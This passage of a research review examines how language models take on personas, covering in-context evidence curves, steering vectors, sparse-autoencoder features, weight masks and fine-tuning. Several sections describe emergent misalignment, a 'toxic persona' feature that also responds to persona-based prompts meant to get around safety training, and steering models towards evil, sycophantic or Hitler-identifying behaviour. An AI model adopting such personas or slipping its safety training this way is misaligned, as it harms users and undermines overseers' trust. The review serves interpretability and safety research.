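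The way a model picks its words can make the change look even more sudden. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the answer flips between 35 and 37 examples, although the log odds only move from −0.08 to +0.08. If it samples a longer reply, the first word can commit it to one character. A model that gives the nurse a probability of 27% might begin with "Lay", which is then further evidence for the nurse. Every hundred transcripts would probably contain about 27 nurse replies and 73 assistant replies, with few blends, even though the model gave both characters substantial probability before each reply.

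### How well the formula predicts behaviour

In the main experiment, Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with five sets of 1,000 statements, which express psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 29 steering strengths, and steered each model at the one layer where steering worked best. For every combination of length and strength, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each ending in a random question. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits and averaged the probability of the in-character answer over the 100 sequences. This gave 725 averages for each persona and model, to which they fitted the four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$.

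| Model | Correlation for held-out averages | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A follow-up with Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98 for held-out averages, although that model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

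For the held-out averages, Bigelow and colleagues left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time. This is a fair test of whether steering and examples combine as the formula predicts. It doesn't test whether the formula extends to contexts longer than those used in the fit. Each new persona also needs its own four constants.

Correlation also does little to distinguish a gradual switch from an abrupt one when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If log odds are spread evenly between −6 and 6, a step from 0 to 1 at the crossover has a correlation of 0.94 with the smooth sigmoid. A correlation of 0.98 is only slightly higher, so it is weaker evidence of a gradual switch than it may seem.

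The formula holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the range was about −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the last two. Outside that range, the model's answers drifted towards a 50/50 split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples, when the formula predicts near certainty. For phi-4-mini, the model that didn't respond to steering, $a$ is effectively 0. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model might represent the persona non-linearly or not at all, or that their method failed to find the right vector.

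The model also has only two options, the persona and everything else. If a context contains both nurse-like and programmer-like answers, "everything else" for the nurse includes the programmer and the default assistant, whose shares change as the context grows. The nurse's log odds against that mixture need not follow the simple curve.

Larger models show a similar curve when they have to infer the character. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. The share of answers in which the model identified as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve with a crossover near six facts. At the same time, its answers to unrelated questions became less aligned with human values. Lists of bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes produced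 essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples, which suggests that the examples have to point to a character the model already knows well.

Another experiment by Berczi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single running total of evidence. They mixed Hitler facts inside formatting tags with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI. The model adopted the Hitler persona almost every time when the final question had tags, but stayed closer to the default assistant when it didn't. The examples were the same in both cases, so the model must have given more weight to those whose format matched the question. Berczi and colleagues describe this as a separate belief for each format, but attention heads that attend to similarly formatted examples could have the same effect without storing any belief.

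They also call the result largely role-play, noting that models often recognise that the user wants them to pick up a persona. The evidence may therefore change the model's estimate of what the user wants, as well as or instead of its estimate of who is speaking.

### How an average can hide a threshold

Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data for single prompts. This seriously limits its use for deciding whether switches are gradual, because a model that switches abruptly can produce the same averages.

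To see this, combine the steering and the examples into one push, $s = a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. Suppose that each prompt $i$ has its own threshold $T_i$. Below the threshold the model always answers as the assistant, and above it always as the nurse. The average probability of the nurse's answer is then the share of prompts whose threshold lies below $s$. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with centre $-b$ and scale 1, that share is

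$$P(T_i \le s) = \sigma(s + b) = \sigma\left(a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

This is the same as the belief-updating formula. The two models predict the same average at every steering strength and number of examples, so collecting more averages can't distinguish them. With the constants from the worked example, half of the prompts would switch between 24 and 50 examples. Variation on that scale is plausible, since the examples, their order and the final question all changed between sequences.

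The two models do make different predictions about single prompts. At 25 examples, both give an average of 27%.

| At 25 examples | Gradual change | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a single prompt | About 27% in each | Near 0% in 73 of 100, near 100% in 27 |
| Log odds over many prompts | One cluster around −1 | Two clusters, perhaps near −6 and +6 |
| Effect of more examples | The cluster moves up | Prompts jump from the lower cluster to the upper one |

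Prompts would also vary in a gradual model, so its cluster would have some width. This variation flattens the average curve. If the log odds varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, the average curve would rise about half as steeply as the curve for any one prompt. The fitted values of $a$ and $\gamma$ would then be too low for a single conversation, even if the belief-updating account were correct.

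Bigelow and colleagues calculated a probability for each sequence before averaging, so a histogram of the log odds near the crossover would need no new experiment. It would be even more informative to fix one question and one order of examples and track the log odds as the examples are added one at a time, because this would remove the differences between prompts.

Two clusters could come from a router that chooses the persona, or from a gradual learner that one very revealing example moved a long way. Steering is a better test because its strength can change by any amount while the text stays the same. A transformer's logits vary continuously with its activations, so they can't jump as the strength increases. If the switch were abrupt, the curve for each prompt would rise far more steeply than the average curve, at a strength that differs between prompts.

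### What happens in single prompts

Existing results show that steering affects some prompts differently from others, whereas the formula assumes it affects them all equally. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of building steering vectors. Every type of vector raised the average logit difference in favour of the intended behaviour, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction. In the six datasets that responded worst to steering, about half of the samples moved in the opposite direction. When there are only two answers, the logit difference is the log odds, so $a$ seems to differ between prompts in sign as well as size.

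*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a later study of 36 datasets, found that steering worked better for datasets where the activation differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. This variation is evidence against a constant shift in the log odds. The log odds could still change smoothly by a different amount in each prompt, so it isn't evidence for an abrupt switch.

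Steering can also control a model's average behaviour finely. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*Persona Dosing*, 2026) trained a network to shift the activations of three models towards traits such as sycophancy. They measured how strongly the models showed each trait on ten questions at several steering strengths, then used the results to calculate the strength needed for a target score and tested it on ten new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

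An average of 60 could come from answers that are all moderately sycophantic, or from a mixture of extreme and ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues give one example that suggests the answers are moderate. Asked to agree that modern architecture lacks charm, the model called the question nuanced at 20, praised it at 40, agreed at 60 and agreed emphatically at 80. But they chose this example for readability, and a single trait can come in degrees even if a whole character can't. A reply can be slightly sycophantic, but it's less clear what a reply halfway between the nurse and the programmer would be. Sun and colleagues report only average marker rates for their half-and-half mixtures of two characters' caches, so their results leave the same uncertainty.

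In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked changes within individual texts. They stopped Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The ratings changed fairly smoothly, and a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted them well. The model can therefore make intermediate judgments about a single text. But each rating was an average of the eleven possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and judging a story's mood is different from speaking as a character.

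Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) tested blending most directly in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences that each followed one of three random sets of rules for which symbol comes next. To predict the next symbol, a model had to infer which rules applied. They calculated an activation vector for each set of rules, then replaced the model's own combination of the three vectors at each position with a random mixture.

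Steering the model to a mixture of three sets of rules, weighted 50%, 30% and 20%, moved its output towards a blend of their predictions in roughly those proportions. If the model simply selected the most likely rules, the output should have matched the first set's predictions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal blend fell from 0.23 to 0.06, compared with 0.09 when steering to the most likely rules alone. The average gap between the two is modest, but it was largest where the three weights were similar, which is where selection and blending differ most.

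This rules out all-or-nothing selection in the later layers of those small models. It's less certain that personas in large models work the same way. When Yan, Yang and Zhong gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three characters, the weight on the correct persona vector rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They didn't change the weights on the persona vectors to see how the output responded, and they leave steering along these vectors to future work.

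### What a good fit says about the mechanism

Even a gradual curve for every prompt wouldn't show that the model was weighing beliefs about characters. In the original experiment, a new statement about manipulating people may resemble an earlier one in the context, and the model could simply copy the earlier answer. A close match becomes more likely as examples are added, so the in-character answer would become more common even if the model had no representation of a manipulative person. Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers doesn't prevent this.

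Researchers have already had this dispute about a task that involves no characters. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words generated by moving between neighbouring points on a grid or a ring. The model learns to predict a valid neighbour, and its progress follows the same sigmoid. It may do this by inferring the shape, or its predictions may come entirely from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

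Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that both processes operate. In contexts that mixed the two shapes equally, they found the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular parts of the activation space, which they present as evidence that the model represents both at once. However, the text alternated between stretches of grid and stretches of ring, and they averaged each word's activations over many positions. A model that represented only one shape at a time could produce the same averages.

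Their interventions also don't fully rule out copying from the context. Replacing the last position's activation in a ring context with one from a grid context transferred the preference for grid neighbours almost completely in late layers, even for neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring context. But a late activation may already contain an answer copied from the grid context. Steering is more informative because it applies one vector to every prompt. It recovered about 45% of the difference between the two contexts, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. However, steering had much less effect on the neighbours missing from the ring context, which suggests that copying still mattered.

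The fit shows that, for personas, steering at moderate strengths shifts the log odds by about the same amount on average whether the context holds two examples or fifty. This counts against the idea that steering works only after the context has brought out the persona. It's compatible with a position in a shared space, a credence that the model recalculates at each token, or a threshold that varies between prompts.

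*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) proposes a stricter test of belief updating than fitting a curve. The test uses the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't change on average when it generates further data itself, because its own guesses contain no new information. Suppose a model gives the nurse's answer with a probability of 27%. It then answers several more questions by sampling from its own probabilities, and each answer is added to the context. Over many such continuations, the average probability of the nurse's answer to the original question should still be 27%. If it rose to 40%, the model would be treating its own answers as new evidence for the nurse. A model could fail this test even if its average learning curve were a perfect sigmoid.

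## Whether personas share directions or use separate circuits

A smooth rise in average log odds doesn't show which parts of the network produce a persona's answers. The nurse and the programmer could be two settings of the same components (the shared-space account), or each could depend on its own components (routing to separate circuits). Researchers have looked for shared components mainly with persona vectors. To look for separate ones, they list the internal features or weights that each persona uses and count how many appear on both lists. Each method is biased towards one answer, because subtracting two averages to get a persona vector always gives a single direction, and two lists compiled from different texts will always differ to some extent.

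### How researchers extract a persona vector

Most work on persona vectors follows an automated procedure from Chen and colleagues. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to build ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five dimensions. For calmness, the procedure works like this:

1. A powerful language model writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for calm behaviour and the other discourages it. The model also writes 40 questions that should reveal the trait, and a scoring guide.
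2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its residual stream.
3. The difference of means between the calm answers and the others gives the vector.
4. The researchers steer with the vector at one layer, at several strengths, while the model answers the remaining questions. A judge model scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait, from 0 to 100.

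The table gives some of the scores that Feng and colleagues obtained.

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

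Scores for calm and dependable behaviour started near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise. Self-interest scores barely changed, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. For the other traits in the table, moving the activations along the vector was sufficient to produce the trait. The scores at strength −1 come closer to testing whether the vector is necessary, but subtracting a vector can push the activations towards the opposite trait as well as cancelling the trait already present.

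Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples and fine-tuning all act along the same vectors. For system prompts, this is largely true by construction, because each vector is the difference between the effects of two sets of system prompts. The results for examples and fine-tuning are better evidence for shared directions, since neither was used to make the vectors.

The directions also seem to form before the default assistant does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found vectors for four traits in the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its pre-training, and vectors from pre-training still largely worked for steering the finished chat models. However, different ways of eliciting a trait gave vectors that emphasised different facets of it. A persona vector therefore depends on the method as well as the model, which is consistent with the non-identifiability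 of steering vectors.

### Adding and scaling vectors

If personas are positions in a shared space, combining movements along several directions should produce a persona. Feng and colleagues tested this by turning a 44-item personality questionnaire into scenarios and scoring the model's behaviour, because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match what they do.

For most traits, the score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both Extraversion and Agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept Extraversion high and lowered Agreeableness.

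One of the subtraction tests is less informative than it looks. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised Extraversion more than the outgoing vector did alone. But the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and if they were exact opposites, then

$$v_{\text{outgoing}} - v_{\text{solitary}} = v_{\text{outgoing}} - (-v_{\text{outgoing}}) = 2\,v_{\text{outgoing}}$$

so this would just be the scaling test again. The opposition itself is unsurprising, since a prompt that discourages outgoing behaviour is much like one that asks for solitary behaviour.

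Traits from different dimensions can overlap too. The nervous and careless vectors pointed in partly the same direction, perhaps because anxious people in the training text often make mistakes. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the expected effect of such overlap. Let $c$ be the dot product of two trait directions of length 1. If $c$ is 0 or more and the first vector is already at full strength, then under the paper's assumptions a strength of about $1 - c$ for the second is enough to express both traits, apart from a correction term, because the first vector already supplies part of the second. But a trait is harder to remove by subtraction the more its direction overlaps with that of a trait the researcher wants to keep.

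Feng and colleagues then let the mixture change during a conversation. Before each reply, the model estimated how much of each trait the situation called for, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the software added the corresponding sum of vectors. This method won up to 91% of comparisons in a test with 800 dialogue scenes. However, the model could also read a written profile of each character, such as a family doctor or the owner of a food truck. The owner's truck, recipes and trouble with permits came from the profile, while the vectors adjusted the owner's mood when the queue got too long. The result therefore doesn't show that trait vectors can add up to a whole character.

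### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues tried to find out how many traits the procedure works for. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sorted each trait by its average score without steering and by the increase at the highest strength:

- A natural trait scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points.
- A steerable trait scored below 70 and rose by at least 10 points.
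- An intractable trait scored below 70 and hardly rose, or the model would not produce the examples needed to make a vector.

| Type of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
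| Agent carrying out tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

There are 18 general traits for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any "evil" examples. In Qwen3-8B, the five most steerable traits included hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination. Without steering, the models behaved much as their developers presumably wanted. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones.

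The audit shows that persona vectors mostly move a model away from its defaults. It's less clear whether natural traits have their own directions, because a score that starts at 90 can't rise by much, and the audit didn't test steering in the negative direction, which lowered calmness in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Zeng and colleagues also didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, and they describe their claims as behavioural, not mechanistic.

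They then steered Qwen3-8B with two traits at a time, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits persisted in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened sharply in 40.

| Pair | Both survive | One dominates | Both weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A natural trait appears without its vector, so it weakens only if the other vector suppresses it. A steerable trait depends on its vector and can fail whenever adding both vectors disrupts the model.

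These results are much less tidy than the sums in Feng and colleagues' study, but that may be because both vectors were at maximum strength. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either one, and an activation that far from normal could spoil the reply whether or not the traits share a space. Repeating the test with the length of the sum held constant would show how many of the 40 failures come from a conflict between traits.

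### Whether a persona prompt acts like one constant vector

A persona vector and a prompt may produce the same trait through different changes inside the model. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers extracted three directions for different aspects of empathy, such as acknowledging a person's feelings, then measured how ten personas, including an empathetic and a cynical one, shifted the activations in layer 15. About 97% of the squared size of these shifts lay outside the three directions.

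This small share is only weak evidence against shared directions. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would have only 3/4096, or about 0.07%, of its squared size inside any three of them. The persona shifts have roughly 40 times as much there. The comparison is rough because activations aren't spread evenly over all the dimensions, but the prompts seem to use the empathy directions while also changing a lot else. A cynic differs from an empathetic listener in more than empathy, so three directions could hardly capture the whole difference.

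Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined how the effect of a prompt changes from token to token. They took a reply that a model had written under a trait prompt and ran the same reply through the model again without the prompt. The difference in the residual stream at token $i$ is the prompt's effect there:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

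Ordinary steering would exactly reproduce the prompt's effect only if $\Delta_i$ were the same vector at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. Attention to either the persona words themselves or a summary stored later in the prompt could easily produce this pattern.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore built a steering method whose strength depends on the current activation:

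$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\ w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The direction $v$ is still the same at every token, but the small function $\lambda$ sets how far to move along it. Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The table compares methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each score measures how strongly the replies expressed the trait, at a steering strength that made them as coherent as prompted replies.

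| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, trained constant vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, trained constant vector | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Trait prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

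Among methods with the same training, varying the steering strength across tokens added between 9 and 25 points when steering at one layer. When steering at all layers, it made little difference and lowered the score in one model. Constant steering at every layer can therefore produce the trait as well as a prompt does, even though it doesn't match the prompt's effect on each token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens. With single-layer steering, activations at the steered layer resembled the prompted ones less than unsteered activations did, but they became more similar in later layers.

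From layer 10 onwards in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer method with varying strength came closer to a prompt's effect than another prompt for the same trait did. Averaging across prompts would help even a crude imitation do this. If five prompts share a common effect and each adds unrelated changes of the same size, two of them will be $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as either is from the common effect. A method trained on all five could therefore come closer than another prompt just by learning what they share. The result still suggests that part of what any one persona prompt does to the activations reflects its wording more than the persona.

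A single direction with varying strength modeled these three traits well, but training barely reduced the error for several kinds of formatting instruction. A character is also more complex than a trait such as sycophancy, so the nurse would probably need several directions, each with its own pattern across tokens.

### Counting the features that personas share

The case for separate circuits begins with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as dogs or sarcasm. An attribution graph then traces which features contributed to other features and to the output on a particular prompt.

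Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, used these tools to compare eight personas in Gemma-2-2B. On average, two personas shared 21.3% of their features. The measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarities ranged from 0.159 to 0.271. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, mostly in layers 21 to 24. Amplifying these features by a factor of 1.0 to 1.5 reliably shifted the output towards the persona.

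An overlap of 21.3% is larger than it sounds, because two equally long lists with that Jaccard similarity have about 35% of their features in common. More importantly, personas write about different things in different words. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so the signature features are close to the output, where features tend to promote particular words. A pirate and an accountant would probably have separate features for "treasure" and "invoice" even if one mechanism chose both characters. To separate mechanism from vocabulary, researchers would need to measure how much the features overlap between two wordings of the same persona, and between two topics with the persona held fixed.

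Counting sparse autoencoder features can also make one mechanism look like two, because these autoencoders often split a single idea into several narrower features. A slightly anxious character and a very anxious one could then activate different features, even though their activations differ only in how far they lie along one direction.

The amplification result shows that the signature features are sufficient to bring out a persona. The separate-circuits hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that switching off the nurse's signature features should disrupt the nurse persona and leave the programmer intact, while switching off the programmer's should do the reverse. Murugan's steering result can't test that prediction.

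In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) took more care to exclude features that only track the wording of the prompt. They gave Gemma-3-4B four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They then changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as" and kept only the features that stayed active at the tokens between turns. This filter removes features that respond to the phrase "You are", but not those that respond to the word "dog".

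The overlap shrank with depth. The four personas and the default assistant had 24 features in common at layer 9 of 34, 20 at layer 17, and only 9 at layer 22. From layer 9 to layer 22, the share of the selected features that each of the five used fell from 53–58% to 26–35%. The trend with depth is more reliable than any single figure, because the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers selected features. They discarded features that were about equally common in every setting, which hides sharing, and features that were active in too few samples, which could hide features specific to one persona.

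The features that distinguished the personas mostly concerned tone and subject matter, with labels such as "gritty" for the janitor, "teacher" for the teacher and "young child" for the dog. When Danilov and colleagues steered the default assistant with these features, 94% of the tone features and 71% of the subject features from layer 22 still had a consistent effect. They had already dropped features with no consistent effect anywhere, so the percentages are somewhat inflated. Still, if each persona used a separate circuit, the dog's features should have little effect on the assistant. The later layers seem to process these features in the same way whichever persona is active.

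Two features in layer 9 look more like part of a switch. One was active in 7.7% of the assistant's samples and in 91% to 100% of the samples for each persona. The other was active in 4.3% of the assistant's samples and in nearly all of those for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% for the teacher, whose manner was closest to the assistant's. Suppressing both made the model write like an assistant attempting to portray a character, so their causal effect extends beyond vocabulary. But the same two features are active for every persona, so they could help determine whether the model plays a character rather than which one. Danilov and colleagues also allow that the state may be graded, unlike a router that picks one persona at a time.

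### Specific inputs to a shared pathway

One small case suggests how persona-specific and shared parts of a model might work together. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know and offered to play with blocks. It gave the right answer when it was told it was a graduate student or given no persona.

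In the attribution graph, the words "preschool student" led to features for young children, then to features for a child speaking and for the assistant playing a role. These features fed a pathway that produces "I don't know". A feature for difficult problems also contributed to that pathway. This feature was active for the graduate student persona too, but wasn't enough to cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona answered correctly, and turning it up on that question made a refusal more likely.

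Steering with one child feature at three times its strength also made the model answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age. Kauvar describes the case as a preliminary look at a single graph, so it is weak evidence. If the same pattern holds in other cases, researchers comparing features would find little overlap in the child features and a lot in the refusal pathway, and the total overlap would depend mostly on which part of the network they counted.

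### What masking weights adds

Ye and colleagues looked for separate circuits in the weights, using masks that keep only the weights most important to a persona. Unlike a persona vector, which leaves the whole network in place, these masks remove up to 60% of the connections in each layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this could damage abilities that coarse benchmarks don't detect. Accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU fell only from 37.8% to 36.2%, but the unmasked model already scored fairly poorly.

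Ye and colleagues present one experiment as a test of necessity. It used the Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of letters. Llama-3-8B normally answered as an ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging). With a mask for INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving), it answered as that type. The researchers then restored one weight matrix at a time and left the others masked.

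| Weights restored | Introvert / extravert | Sensing / intuitive | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| Attention queries, layer 0 | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| MLP matrix, layer 3 | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| MLP matrix, layer 25 | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

Restoring most attention matrices changed little, while restoring certain MLP matrices undid part of the new personality. Ye and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork is a causal pathway. However, the restored weights are the ones the mask had removed, so the experiment shows that the masked model gives INFP answers partly because those weights are missing. It doesn't show that an ordinary model prompted to be an INFP needs the weights the mask kept. To test that, researchers would have to start with the unmasked model, give it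 the INFP prompt and remove only the weights specific to that type.

A second gap is the lack of a mask made from neutral text. Removing more than half of a network's weights will probably change its questionnaire answers in some way, so the useful comparison is with an equally large mask unrelated to personality.

The overlap figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that masks isolate personas. Before any step to separate them, the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking had a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 with one pruning method and 0.24 with another. If each mask keeps 40% of the weights, two random masks would have a similarity of

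$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{0.4 + 0.4 - 0.16} = 0.25$$

so the second figure is about what chance would give. By contrast, if the 1.3% difference between masks for opposite personality types counts all the weights, their similarity is about 0.97. Introverts and extraverts would then share almost everything, while two related kinds of ambition share much less. The texts used to make the masks could explain this better than the personas could, since the personality examples probably had a common format.

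Ye and colleagues reduced the overlap further with a contrastive method that prevents the masks for two opposing personas from sharing weights. Because the method imposes this separation, low overlap between the masks can't be evidence that the original model uses separate circuits.

They also combined masks, blending 70% introversion with 30% thinking. This changed the introvert/extravert score from 5/9 to 8/6 and the thinking/feeling score from 8/12 to 10/10, while the perceiving/judging score stayed at 9/10. Proportional blending is easier to explain if personas use common components to different degrees. On balance, the masking results fit the shared-space account at least as well as the account they were meant to support.

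### Whether fine-tuned and prompted personas use the same mechanism

The case for shared directions would be stronger if they also explained personas that no prompt requested. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o. They compared the activity of its sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

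The feature with the strongest influence responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also responded strongly to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. The feature therefore responds to both fine-tuned and prompted personas, and may help produce both, but they showed its causal role only for fine-tuning. Turning it down while the model is given one of those prompts would show whether prompted villain personas also depend on it.

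No single feature accounted for all of the bad character's behavior. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents and linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

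Zeng and colleagues' work on the "evil" trait gives further support for shared directions. Because gpt-oss-20b wouldn't write evil examples, they extracted the vector from a version that others had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer, though individual scores varied enormously. The original model could evidently still use a direction taken from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to have made the direction easier to activate without replacing the mechanisms that respond to it.

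Fine-tuning may do more than move the model to a new position, however. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave versions of Qwen3 1,000 personas by prompt and estimated how many directions carried the differences between them. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$th main direction, the measure is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

which is 4 when four directions carry equal variance and 1 when one direction carries it all. Moving every persona by the same amount leaves this number unchanged. After fine-tuning on insecure code it fell, especially near the output, so the prompted personas had become less distinct from one another. The study trained only one model in each condition, but this suggests that prompted and fine-tuned personas share a space that fine-tuning can distort.

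Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a difference between fine-tuning and steering that a simple shared mechanism doesn't explain. They trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to others. With $p$ for the rate of unsafe answers and $\Phi^{-1}$ for a transformation that stretches rates near 0 and 1, the results mostly fell near a line:

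$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other subject}}) \approx a + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training subject}})$$

The slope $\beta$ depended on which layers the training could change. From medical advice to DIY advice, it was 0.63 when training changed only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the top three. By contrast, the slope showed no consistent trend with depth when the original Qwen2.5-14B was steered with vectors from an unsafe fine-tuned model. This steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers.

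This counts against the idea that fine-tuning a layer adds a persona vector at that layer. It's weaker evidence against shared directions, because a weight change in layer 3 could still move the activations in layer 20 along the same direction that a prompt uses. For sycophancy, depth made almost no difference to the slope, so the pattern doesn't hold for all personas. Mukherjee and colleagues don't settle on an explanation. Measuring how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the steering vector at the middle layers would show whether changes to early and late layers produce unsafe behaviour through the same mechanism.

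## What pulls a model back to its default assistant character

If personas are positions along shared directions, one of those directions might measure how close the current character is to the default assistant. Such a direction would help explain drift towards the assistant and away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for it in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

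### Finding the axis

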